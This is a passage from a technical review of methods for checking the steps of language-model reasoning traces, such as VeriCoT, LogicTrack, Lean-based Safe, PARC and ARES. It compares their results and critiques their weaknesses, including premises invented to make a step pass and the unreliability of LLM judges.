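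These figures also test the method only indirectly. VeriCoT was developed because a right answer can follow from a wrong step, but Feng and colleagues measure its precision by whether the answers are right. A better test would compare its labels with people's judgements of the same steps.

The last row shows that almost no traces pass without generated premises (about 13 of the 400 on ProofWriter and about two of the 367 on SARA). In this variant, steps that introduce information from a document or from common sense only have to be consistent with what came before. Steps that draw inferences must follow from the formulas already in place, and they rarely do. Nearly all of VeriCoT's passes therefore depend on premises that a language model added after the trace was finished. The low pass rate doesn't show that the reasoning was bad, since people also leave obvious premises unstated.

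When a trace failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors and had it revise its reasoning, which raised the share of traces that passed to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Revision had an even larger effect on the variant without generated premises, whose pass rate rose from 2.9% to 29.7% on BioASQ and from 0.6% to 16.1% on SARA. The share of right answers changed by less than two points in both cases. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from restating the reasoning in a form that passes, which may make it clearer but doesn't by itself make it more correct.

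### Premises invented to make a step pass

Premise generation can support any step that doesn't contradict the accepted formulas, because the model can offer the step itself as a premise. That premise is consistent and entails the step, so Z3 will accept it. At this stage the solver can't distinguish a good premise from one added only to make the step pass. The only protection is for the model to avoid suggesting such premises, or for a judge to check them afterwards.

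The model does show some restraint, since many steps end up ungrounded. VeriCoT also has an optional check in which a language model judges the premises. For a premise from a document, the judge reads the document and decides whether it supports the premise. For a common-sense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context. Feng and colleagues also report how often the common-sense premises were necessary for the step:

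| Share of premises that the judge approved | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document supports the premise | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Common-sense premise is acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Common-sense premise is necessary | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

Feng and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the premises are good. The scores are high for individual premises, but a trace needs several, and a single bad one can support a false conclusion. On the tax questions, the judge rejected about one common-sense premise in six. The scores also come from a language model, whose judgment the solver was meant to replace. A VeriCoT pass therefore means that the steps follow if the translations are accurate and the premises are true, and both conditions still depend on a language model's judgment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the formal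 version follows from the inferred premises, but can't guarantee that the original trace or the premises are correct.

An example in VeriCoT's appendix shows a premise that repeats the step it supports. Alice paid Bob $3,200 for farm work, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) of the US tax code applies. One step claims that the section covers all agricultural labour. VeriCoT adds a premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labels it common sense. The premise and the step have the same formula, so the step passes. The text supplied with the question does state that the section applies to agricultural labour, but the premise is a claim about tax law rather than common sense, and the real section is narrower. It exempts farm work from federal unemployment tax only if the employer is below certain limits, such as $20,000 in cash wages in a quarter.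 Alice's payment is far below that, but a trace about a large farm could pass in the same way and be wrong.

The same trace failed because of a different step, which contained the claim that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT labelled this claim untranslatable because it expresses a possibility. The model then deleted it and the trace passed. The doubt may not have mattered here, but a system that rewards deleting doubts will also lead the model to delete doubts that matter.

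A biomedical example shows how a revision can hide a contradiction. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The first trace claimed that large drug molecules can pass through them, but under its accepted premises, only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) can pass, and every large drug molecule is heavier than that. Z3 correctly found a contradiction. The revised trace, which Feng and colleagues present as verified, claims instead that one type of channel, Cx43, lets both small and large molecules through. Its premises include that Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels, that hemichannels pass only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and that all large molecules are heavier than that. Its final step states that a Cx43 channel exists. Together, these formulas entail that no large molecules exist, because any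 large molecule would have to be both within the limit and above it. The formulas count as consistent only because none of them states that a large molecule exists.

Translation can also produce a step that cannot fail the solver's check. In an example from ProofWriter, a step in a trace derives that the mouse is big from two premises: the tiger visits the mouse, and the mouse is big if anything visits it. VeriCoT's formula for this step is, roughly, "If the tiger visits the mouse, and the mouse is big if anything visits it, then the mouse is big". This formula is true whatever the tiger does, because the translator has put the premises inside the claim, so Z3 has only checked a truth of logic. The next two steps have the same form, so the first version of the trace passes its last three steps without asserting its conclusion, that the mouse visits the rabbit. The revised version does assert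 it.

According to an earlier step in the same trace, the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of eating. This contradicts the source text, in which the rabbit also eats the dog, but VeriCoT labels the step ungrounded, not contradictory. In the detailed listing, the sentence about the rabbit appears only as a comment, which a solver ignores. Z3 can find a conflict with a document only if the model has translated the relevant sentence into logic.

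### Checking steps while the model writes

VeriCoT checks a trace only after it is complete. Hu and colleagues object that by then someone may have acted on the answer, and an early error may have spread to later steps. Their system, LogicTrack, checks each step as soon as the model writes it and makes the model backtrack if the step fails.

LogicTrack also makes the reasoning model state its own premises. Every step has three parts:

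- the context, which consists of facts from the question and conclusions from earlier steps
- the explanation, which gives any background knowledge that the step relies on, such as "a father is a parent"
- the conclusion.

LogicTrack prompts the model to use explanations only for links such as synonyms and definitions, never to fill logical gaps. This should make it easier to distinguish the argument's premises from those the checker added. But the prompt also changes how the model writes, so LogicTrack isn't a method for checking existing traces in ordinary prose.

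GPT-4o-mini translates each step into SMT-LIB. Let $\Phi$ be the formulas for the context and explanation, and $q$ the conclusion. Z3 checks the step by refutation, which means testing whether $\Phi$ and $\neg q$ can all be true together. The step passes if they can't. If $\Phi$ contradicts itself, any conclusion would pass, so LogicTrack must also check that $\Phi$ is consistent.

The results go into a score for the step:

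$$SBR = \lambda R_{fidelity} + (1 - \lambda) R_{verify}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $R_{fidelity}$ is 1 if $\Phi$ is consistent, its facts come from the question's premises and not from the statement under test, and any common-sense additions are acceptable. If any of these checks fails, it is 0. $R_{verify}$ is 1 if $\Phi$ entails $q$. It is 0 if $\Phi$ entails $\neg q$, or if the translator can't produce a well-formed formula after several attempts. An undecided step gets partial credit, a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

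Hu and colleagues justify the partial credit by pointing out that a sound step may be too hard for the solver to decide. But their definition doesn't distinguish such a step from one that the solver has shown not to follow. In the earlier invalid argument about John Paul II and the Vatican, Z3 can easily find a counterexample in which he is a gardener. The premises entail neither that he is a pope nor that he isn't, so the step is neither proved nor refuted. Under the definition, it therefore seems to earn $\alpha$, the same credit as a sound step that was too hard for Z3.

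Whether such a step gets through depends on the numbers. LogicTrack accepts a step if its score is at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. If the two parts of the score had equal weight, a step with good premises and $\alpha = 0.5$ would score 0.75 and fail, whereas $\alpha = 0.6$ would bring it to 0.8 and let it pass. When a step fails, the model receives the error report and tries again from that point. It gets at most two new attempts, after which LogicTrack lets through the version with the highest score. Finished traces can therefore contain steps that never passed. (The rule about the average matters only in these traces, because if every step scores at least 0.8, so does the average.)

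Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions. In the table below, "ordinary" means the same model and prompt without the checks.

| Model | Steps verified, ordinary | Steps verified, LogicTrack | Right answer and every step verified, ordinary | Right answer and every step verified, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% | 45.2% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
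| GPT-4o-mini | 62.7% | 81.0% | 21.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.7% | 74.3% | 26.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 81.3% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.1% | 75.2% | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.6% | 69.3% | 16.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.9% | 73.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

The average share of verified steps across the models rose from about 56% to 71%. But Gemini's share fell on three question sets, including the tax questions, where it dropped from 45.0% to 31.6%.

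Some of this increase is built into the method, because LogicTrack rejects steps that fail its test, asks for new ones, and then reports how many steps pass the same test. If a step had a 56% chance of passing, a single independent retry would raise that to 81% even if the model learned nothing from the error report. Real retries aren't independent, since hard steps tend to stay hard, but the calculation shows that the increase is weak evidence of better reasoning. An experiment on the tax questions also suggests that the measure improves when the system selects for it. When Hu and colleagues selected steps only by the fidelity part of the score, GPT-4o-mini's share of verified steps fell from 67.5% to 62.8%. Selecting only by the solver's part raised it to 84.2%, and using both parts raised it to 89.2%. The results would be more convincing if a separate checker, or people, had judged the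 final steps.

LogicTrack still depends on a judge, because GPT-4o-mini also decides whether the explanations are acceptable. Its instructions tell it to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts. In one of the examples in those instructions, the context is that a dog is round and a cat is green, and the explanation is "we don't know if cat is round". The example is labeled inconsistent, although the context doesn't say whether the cat is round.

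### Proving mathematical steps in Lean

Mathematics is a natural place to try full translation because it already has a formal language and its premises are usually explicit. Liu and colleagues' system, Safe, uses Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a program can check. Lean can express far more than the part of SMT-LIB that VeriCoT uses. But this also means that no procedure can decide every statement, so a person or program has to find a proof.

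Safe turns each step into a small theorem. If a solution goes from one inequality to another, the first becomes the premise and the second becomes the goal. For example, "$2x > 6$, so $x > 3$" would become the theorem that for every real number $x$, if $2x > 6$ then $x > 3$. GPT-4o writes the theorem and Lean checks that it is well formed. A second language model, trained to write proofs, then tries to prove it, and Lean checks the proof. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the second model's mistakes do no harm. This is an advantage over asking a language model whether the inequality follows, because no judge model has to be trusted at this point.

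Each step ends up in one of four states:

- it needs no checking, because it only repeats, summarises or introduces something
- translation failed
- translation succeeded and Lean accepted a proof
- translation succeeded but the system found no proof.

A label for sentences that need no checking is sensible because real traces are full of plans and remarks. VeriCoT has no such label, so a single aside that it can't translate into logic makes the whole trace fail.

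Liu and colleagues found that the proof-writing models could prove more than 80% of the theorems in a limited number of attempts. Whole problems are much harder. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one of the two provers they tried, solved 60.2% of a standard set of school, competition and undergraduate problems, using up to 102,400 attempts per problem. This difference supports the idea that splitting an argument makes formal checking more practical. Liu and colleagues also note that Lean handles algebra and number theory well but may struggle to express geometry and combinatorics.

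A missing proof doesn't show that a step is wrong. GPT-4o may have written a false theorem for a correct step, or the theorem may be true but too hard for the prover. None of the four states records that a step is false, although a system could check for this by trying to prove the theorem's negation. Safe uses a small neural network to turn the sequence of states for a solution into a score between 0 and 1. It then combines this with a score from another model, which estimates from the text whether the solution is heading for the right answer. The combined score is an estimate, even though the individual proofs are certain. Liu and colleagues use it to choose among five solutions and report that this leads to better answers.

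### When a step is neither proved nor refuted

Another system makes the opposite choice from VeriCoT about undecided steps. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, split a trace into pairs, each with a statement and the evidence for it, and use Z3 to check whether the evidence supports the statement. If the checker can't reach a conclusion, the step counts as correct. The four systems therefore treat the same situation in four ways:

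| System | Formal tool | Model that writes the formulas | Step neither proved nor refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | Z3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Fails as ungrounded |
| LogicTrack | Z3 | GPT-4o-mini | Gets partial credit |
| Chen and colleagues' | Z3 | o3-mini-high | Counts as correct |
| Safe | Lean 4 | GPT-4o | Gets its own state, which a small network weighs |

The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to rely on a medical argument would probably prefer VeriCoT's rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the trace. Someone looking for definite mistakes in thousands of traces might prefer Chen and colleagues' rule, which raises fewer false alarms. But their rule also rewards a checker for failing to understand a step. Z3 ran successfully in about 72% of their cases, and the score for judging steps was only 0.078 out of 1. That score also drops when the system extracts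 the wrong statements or evidence, so it is weak evidence about Z3 itself.

Chen and colleagues' own example shows how easily the evidence for a statement can just repeat it. The puzzle assigns seven recruits to three branches of an army. One statement is that if X is in transport, W goes to engineering and H and Y serve together. The system extracted that same sentence as evidence, so the check can only succeed. In another step, the reason given for F being an engineering soldier is that F and G can't be in the same branch. That reason doesn't support the conclusion, but the conclusion is true because the puzzle itself assigns F to engineering. A solver that has all the puzzle's conditions will confirm the statement without testing the reason.

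## Keep the claims in ordinary language and name the premises of each

A checker that leaves the trace in English can handle a word like "might", which VeriCoT's translator couldn't put into logic. It also keeps "usually", "suppose" and "unless" where the model wrote them, and nobody has to check whether a formula means the same as the sentence.

On this view, traces are hard to check because they are long, not because they are in English. Most steps rest on only one or two earlier ones. A checker can give a language model a step along with the statements it rests on and ask whether the step follows. A person can check the same few sentences without training in logic.

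### Entailment trees and numbered premises

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents the first large collection of arguments in this form. Three student annotators explained the answers to 1,840 school science questions. Each explanation is a tree with known facts at the bottom and the answer at the top, and each step combines a few sentences into a new one. In one tree, two facts about volcanoes lead to "Eruptions block sunlight", which is combined with a third fact to reach the answer. The annotators had to put a single inference in each step, and they took about 20 minutes per question. The trees contain 5,881 steps. A language model trained on them could rebuild a whole tree without errors for only 35% of questions, even when it received exactly the right facts.

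The annotators' standard for a step was a conclusion that "a person would typically infer", which is looser than entailment. One step combines "an animal's shell is usually hard" with "something hard can be used for protection", and concludes that an animal's shell is usually hard for protection. Most readers would accept this, though it isn't clear how a solver could verify it. This standard suits everyday reasoning, but careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a step meets it.

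*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) has the model name the premises itself. In the paper's format, Natural Program, the model first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then numbers each reasoning step and cites what that step uses, as in "#4 (by #2)". The paper uses natural language instead of program code because code can't represent many kinds of reasoning, such as those that involve quantifiers or words like "likely".

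They tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo could tell valid traces from flawed ones on six kinds of problem, with equal numbers of each:

| What the judge saw | Valid traces accepted | Flawed traces caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, with no worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

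When the model read a whole trace, it approved almost everything, so its accuracy was close to chance. The traces in the first row were in ordinary prose and the others were in Natural Program, so some of the improvement may come from the format. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison, because they differ only in how much the judge could see. The last row shows, though, that removing the irrelevant text didn't help much without a worked example of how to check a step.

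It also didn't help on a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, where accuracy stayed at 51%. Each step depends on all the previous ones, so there is nothing to leave out.

A model can cite the wrong premises for a correct step. In one question, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly subtracted to get 0.46 but cited only the difference, not the March rainfall, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success for rigour, which is fair if the citations are part of the argument. But it also removes a right answer, and using the checker to filter traces slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

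Natural Program doesn't require every premise to be on the list. A step may use the fact that November has 30 days without citing it, and the judge is supposed to reject a step that says 29. This avoids VeriCoT's tendency to invent premises to make a step pass. However, VeriCoT writes down the premises it adds, whereas Natural Program's judge may rely on a false assumption that readers can't see.

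### How PARC finds premises and errors

Natural Program only works on traces that a model wrote in its format. Mukherjee and colleagues start from a finished trace and have a language model find the premises. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

Let $s_i$ be a step and $P_i$ a set of earlier steps. Let $F$ be 1 if someone could verify the step from the given set, and 0 otherwise. $P_i$ is the premise set of $s_i$ if

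$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

The left-hand condition (verifiability) rules out missing premises, and the right-hand one (minimality) rules out unnecessary ones. The definition assumes that only one set of premises meets both conditions for a given step, but several can. If step 2 gives a price and step 5 repeats it, step 6 can cite either. A model that cites step 5 will lose marks if the answer key lists step 2.

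PARC can find premises collectively or in pairs. In the collective method, the model reads the question, all the earlier steps and the current step, and lists every premise at once. In the pairwise method, it considers each earlier step separately and decides whether it is a premise of the current one. A ten-step trace has 45 pairs of steps, so the pairwise method takes much more computation, and it also gives worse results. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the true premises with the pairwise method, up from 94% with the collective one, but the share of its chosen premises that were right fell from 89% to 75%. The model tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly.

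The pairwise question is also awkward in principle, because a conclusion often depends on several premises together. In Dana's argument, "no refund was due" follows from the rule and the supposition that she opened the box, and neither supports it alone.

Once PARC has the premises, it looks for errors in three stages:

1. A language model reads the step by itself and looks for a mathematical error.
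2. A language model reads the step with its premises and decides whether it is logically consistent with them.
3. A program follows the arrows in the dependency graph. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program labels it an accumulation error.

Errors found in stages 1 and 2 are native errors, meaning that the mistake is in the step itself. Suppose Sam buys four pens at $3 each and pays with a $20 note:

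| Step | Earlier steps it rests on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 dollars | None | Native error |
| 2. Sam pays 20 dollars | None | Correct |
| 3. His change is 20 − 14 = 6 dollars | 1, 2 | Accumulation error |
| 4. He gets less than 10 dollars back | 3 | Accumulation error |
| 5. He now has four new pens | None | Correct |

Step 4 is true, since the right change is $8. The label therefore means only that the trace hasn't properly supported a claim, which may still be true. Separating the labels also shows where to repair the trace. Someone who corrects step 1 can redo step 3 and leave steps 2 and 5 alone, whereas a method that discards everything after the first error would lose both.

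### How well models find premises

To test PARC, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. It contains 607 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to problems from four mathematical collections, including GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The final answer is right in 203 solutions and wrong in 214. The other 190 were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error and changed the later steps to match. Accumulation errors were nearly as common as native ones (741 against 764).

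OpenAI's o1-preview model supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with it on four sets of premises and five error labels. The scores below therefore measure agreement with another model, though it seems fairly reliable on problems like these.

Precision is the share of the chosen premises that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct premises that the model chooses, and F1 combines the two.

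| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | GSM8K F1 | MATH precision | MATH recall | MATH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 57.7 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 75.7 | 51.0 | 82.4 | 62.9 |

Recall matters most when naming premises, because a missed premise can make a valid step look unsupported, while a superfluous one only gives the judge an extra sentence to read. For example, Dana's argument ends with "So she did not open it". If the judge is given only the premises that no refund was due and that the clerk gave one anyway, it can find the contradiction but can't connect it to the supposition. It also needs the step that says "Suppose Dana opened it". A missed premise also removes an arrow that the program would have used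 in stage 3 to trace an earlier error.

However, if an extra premise is a faulty step, the program will label a correct step as an accumulation error. On MATH, about three in ten of the premises GPT-4o chose were wrong, so this could happen fairly often.

### Where the gain in error detection comes from

Mukherjee and colleagues summarize the gain as 6 to 16 percentage points, but their full results vary more. Across seven models and four collections of problems, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17, and 27 of the 28 combinations improved. GPT-4o went from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH.

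The results for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers show which steps benefited. "Full context" means that the model saw all the earlier steps and chose the label itself:

| Type of step | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Native error | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
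| Accumulation error | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The largest gains were on accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on a faulty one. With full context, the language model had to detect these itself, whereas in PARC a program finds them from the graph. So a good part of the improvement comes from having a program track dependencies, not from showing the model less irrelevant text. The gain on native errors is better evidence that removing irrelevant text helps. It was 14 points for Llama 3.1 70B but only 7 for GPT-4o, which still missed nearly half of the native errors.

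The judge also became more likely to mark correct steps as wrong. For GPT-4o on MATH, accuracy on solutions with right answers fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, which explains the one combination that got worse overall.

Better premises probably wouldn't fix this. Giving GPT-4o the reference premises instead of its own slightly lowered its accuracy on GSM8K (to 78.7%) and raised it by at most about 3.5 points on any other collection. The main difficulty is judging whether a step follows, and tests with planted errors make that look easier than it is. GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions where the reasoning model had made the errors itself.

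### Reducing steps to subject, verb and object

PARC leaves each step as the model wrote it. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* splits steps further but keeps them in English. A model writes three to six declarative steps and marks each with the earlier steps it depends on, as in "depends_on: 0, 1". GPT-4o then breaks every step into facts "in subject-verb-object form" and must keep the original step's label on each fact.

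The instructions to GPT-4o include an example about whether a nickel fits in a matchbox. One step gives the box's dimensions as 1.5 by 0.75 by 0.5 inches, and it becomes three facts, one for each dimension. Another says the coin is 0.835 inches across and 0.077 inches thick, and it becomes two. The last step, "The nickel fits within the matchbox dimensions", stays whole and depends on both earlier steps. Splitting the steps makes the five measurements easy to inspect, but it doesn't check the conclusion. The conclusion is wrong because the coin is too wide to lie flat in the box, and the box is slightly too shallow for the coin to fit at an angle.

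The paper uses its graphs to choose among traces, not to check steps. It samples 20 traces for each question, compares their graphs, and selects the trace that most resembles the others. On questions where this choice and a majority vote over the answers disagreed, the reasoning was sound in an average of 79.5% of cases when the graph method was right, compared with 57.6% when the vote was right. But traces can resemble each other because they share a mistake, and with Llama 3.1 8B the method lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 7.6 points.

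The form works well for measurements. None of the steps in the nickel example contains "if", "not" or "suppose", so the rules are worth trying on sentences that do.

The conditional "If Dana opened the box, no refund was due" has two clauses, each with its own subject and verb. Splitting it gives "Dana opened the box" and "No refund was due", neither of which is asserted in the trace. Keeping it whole preserves the meaning but breaks the rule that each fact must be independent and have one subject, verb and object. A sensible model would probably keep it whole, so the method works here only if the model breaks that rule.

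A negation of a single fact, such as "Dana did not open the box", keeps its meaning because "did not open" can serve as the verb. A negation that covers more than one fact can change meaning when it is split. "Dana did not both open the box and lose the receipt" allows her to have done one or the other. The separate claims "Dana did not open the box" and "Dana did not lose the receipt" rule out both.

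A supposition such as "Suppose Dana opened the box" is phrased as a command, but the model that writes the trace may use only declarative sentences that state a fact or conclusion. The nearest permitted version is "Dana opened the box", marked as depending on nothing, which looks exactly like a fact from the question. The dependency labels can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that plain arrows couldn't in Dana's graph.

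The inherited labels also become less precise as the units get smaller. Suppose a step says "Anna is 12 and Ben is 9", and Anna's age comes from step 1 and Ben's from step 2. After the split, both ages are labeled as depending on both steps. An error about Anna in step 1 then seems to affect Ben's age, so the new graph fails PARC's test of minimality even if the original passed.

### Giving each claim a probability

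PARC gives every step a definite label, so a single wrong verdict early in a trace can change the labels of everything that depends on it. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, call this way of handling propagated errors "brittle". Their own method, ARES, gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. It relies on a judge, usually a language model, that estimates how probable it is that some premises entail a claim. ARES takes the statements in the question as given, and then works as follows:

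1. Start with the given statements. (If some are doubtful, include each with its own probability.)
2. Ask the judge how probable it is that the statements kept so far entail the next claim.
3. Keep the claim with that probability. If the judge said 0.8, keep it in about 80% of runs and drop it in the rest.
4. Continue to the end of the trace, using only the claims kept in this run.
5. Repeat the whole process many times and average the judge's estimates for each claim.

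Suppose the judge gives claim A a probability of 0.8. Claim B relies on A, and the judge gives it 0.9 when A is among the premises and 0.1 when it isn't. The score for B is then

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

In general, the score of the $k$-th claim after $n$ given statements is

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \Pr[\alpha]\; E(C(\alpha),\, C_{n+k})$$

where $\alpha$ is one possible selection of the earlier statements, $\Pr[\alpha]$ is the chance that ARES keeps exactly that selection, $C(\alpha)$ is the statements in it, and $E$ is the judge's estimate. The number of selections doubles with every extra statement, which is why ARES samples them.

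This deals with small doubts that add up. If a conclusion needs all seven of the 95% premises from the earlier example, and the judge recognises that it does, the conclusion will score about 70%.

ARES also catches claims that rest on an earlier mistake. In one artificial puzzle from You and colleagues, the trace derives the symbol SG from AZ, although no rule allows it, and then correctly applies a rule to get from SG to C6. A judge that read the whole trace rejected the first step but approved the second. ARES gave both steps a score of 0, because it had dropped SG before it reached C6.

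The table shows how well three methods found faulty steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The scores are averages of F1 for sound and unsound steps:

| Test set | ARES | Judge sees every earlier claim | Judge sees the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematical solutions, some altered) | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench (long traces) | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial puzzles) | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
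| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |

ARES does far better on ClaimTrees and the recipes, where the researchers removed a rule or an ingredient so that the error would spread. On ClaimTrees it stayed above 89 even with 50 steps. On the other two sets it beats the best alternative by little or not at all. You et al. explain that errors in natural traces spread less and that annotators don't always mark them when they do. This fits the finding by Lee et al. that most erroneous steps in long traces were unconnected to the final answer. The choice of judge matters too. With the small model Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees.

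The "guarantees" in the paper's title concern sampling. For a trace with ten derived claims, 265 runs give at least a 90% chance that all ten estimates fall within 0.1 of their true scores. But the true score is only the score the judge would give on average if ARES tried every selection. If the judge gives a 95% probability that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives at the Vatican, more runs will bring the estimate closer to 0.95 even though the argument is invalid. As You and colleagues acknowledge, a poorly calibrated judge makes the scores unreliable. They also point out that ARES can't detect an error inside a claim, so someone has to split the trace properly first.

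ARES also treats two kinds of doubt the same way in its scores. In one of the paper's examples, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the pavement at sunset, and a judge might give a probability of 0.85 that she is going for an evening run. Here 0.85 means that the inference is reasonable but uncertain. In a proof, where a step is either valid or not, it would mean that the judge isn't sure which.

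Suppositions cause trouble here too. Nothing in Dana's story entails that she opened the box, so ARES would usually drop that supposition. "No refund was due" would then get a low score even though it follows validly. The conclusion would probably still score well, because the given facts entail it without the supposition.

### The judge is also a language model

The main objection to all these methods is that a language model decides whether each step follows, and language models, including newer ones, make mistakes. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested o4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on samples from PRMBench. The models classified between 70% and 82% of steps correctly and identified the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. These are small, cheap models, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. Telling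 the models the correct final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, so their mistakes don't seem to come from not knowing it.

Asking the judge several times removes only some of its mistakes. On simple word problems, Natural Program's judge accepted 86% of valid traces with one vote per step and 92% with ten, but the share of flawed traces it caught rose only from 38% to 40%. Voting helps when a judge's answers vary, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

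Some of these mistakes come from misunderstanding what a sentence means. In one question, Melanie had 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents gave her more pennies. The question asks how many pennies she has now. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and added them. The judge accepted this because a penny can be a coin or an amount of money. Such a mistake may be harder to catch when the judge sees only the cited premises, because the omitted sentences contain part of the evidence that the question is about coins.

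Labelling mistakes also add up over a long trace. In PARC's tests on MATH, GPT-4o labelled 91.8% of steps correctly in solutions with right answers. If its mistakes were independent, it would label every step of a correct ten-step solution correctly only about 43% of the time. Its accuracy on the easier GSM8K solutions was 99.8%. Even at that rate, a correct trace with 456 pieces, the average for QwQ-32B on competition problems, would pass without a false alarm only about a third of the time. A rule that every step must pass is therefore impractical for long traces, however small the units.

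The best reply is that full translation into formulas still depends on a fallible model, since VeriCoT uses one to produce its formulas and premises, and fewer people can find the model's mistakes there. When PARC's judge makes a mistake, anyone who understands the subject can read the step and a few English sentences and overrule it. The judge's error rate can also be measured by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same steps.

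This reply is persuasive for steps that depend on the meaning of words, where a formula would only hide the difficulty. It is much less persuasive for calculation. PARC uses a language model to check whether 4 × 3 is 14, which a calculator would get right every time.

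## Formalise the parts that allow it and audit the rest

A program can reliably do arithmetic, detect when a step cites a later one, and test whether a robot has entered a forbidden square. That is a good reason to use a program, rather than the language model judging the trace, to check the mechanical parts.

Formalisation should stop there because other sentences lose meaning when translated into logic, like the doubt about tax law that a model deleted because VeriCoT had no formula for it. Hu and colleagues, whose system puts every step through a solver, observe that earlier solver-based work mostly dealt with tasks already close to logic or with structured fields such as mathematics and programming. Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, call complete translation a bottleneck. They prompt the model to formalise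 only the relevant variables and predicates and to leave the rest in English. With GPT-4o, this method beat ordinary chain of thought on all seven test sets, by 3.8 percentage points on average. But no program reads the symbols, so the model can still make mistakes in them.

Two papers from 2024 had already tested parts of this idea. *CoMAT* (Leang, Gema and Cohen, 2024) has a model rewrite a question as equations and then solve them without a solver. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on olympiad problems in English from 21.3% to 29.5%, but lowered Qwen2-72B's on algebra word problems from 79.1% to 72.4%. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) has the model write its reasoning as the printed output of an imaginary Python program, in which every step has a name, inputs and an output. Accuracy on 23 varied tasks was about the same as with ordinary prose (86.4% against 85.5%), and 99.3%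 of the steps were well formed, so a program could parse them. In one test, removing an input that a step needed didn't lower accuracy, because the model could still read the missing value elsewhere in the trace. A step's declared inputs therefore don't show what the model used.

### How VeryTrace represents a trace

VeryTrace, the system by Zhong and colleagues, adds the missing program. It translates a trace into a small language built around a state, which is a set of named variables with their current values. For Sam's purchase, the state might start as pens = 4, price = 3 and paid = 20. The language also has a context with three lists:

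- facts, which describe the starting conditions and may stop being true later
- assumptions, which hold throughout, such as "the robot moves one square at a time"
- constraints, which the trace must satisfy either at every step ("never enter a forbidden square") or only at the end ("reach the target").

Each step names its premises, makes one claim, and has one of four types:

| Type | What it does | How VeryTrace checks it |
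|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | Evaluates an expression and updates the state | A program recalculates it |
| ASSUME | Brings in a premise from the context | A language model judges whether it is consistent with the context |
| DEDUCE | Draws an inference under a named schema | A language model judges whether it follows |
| CONCLUDE | States the final answer | A language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

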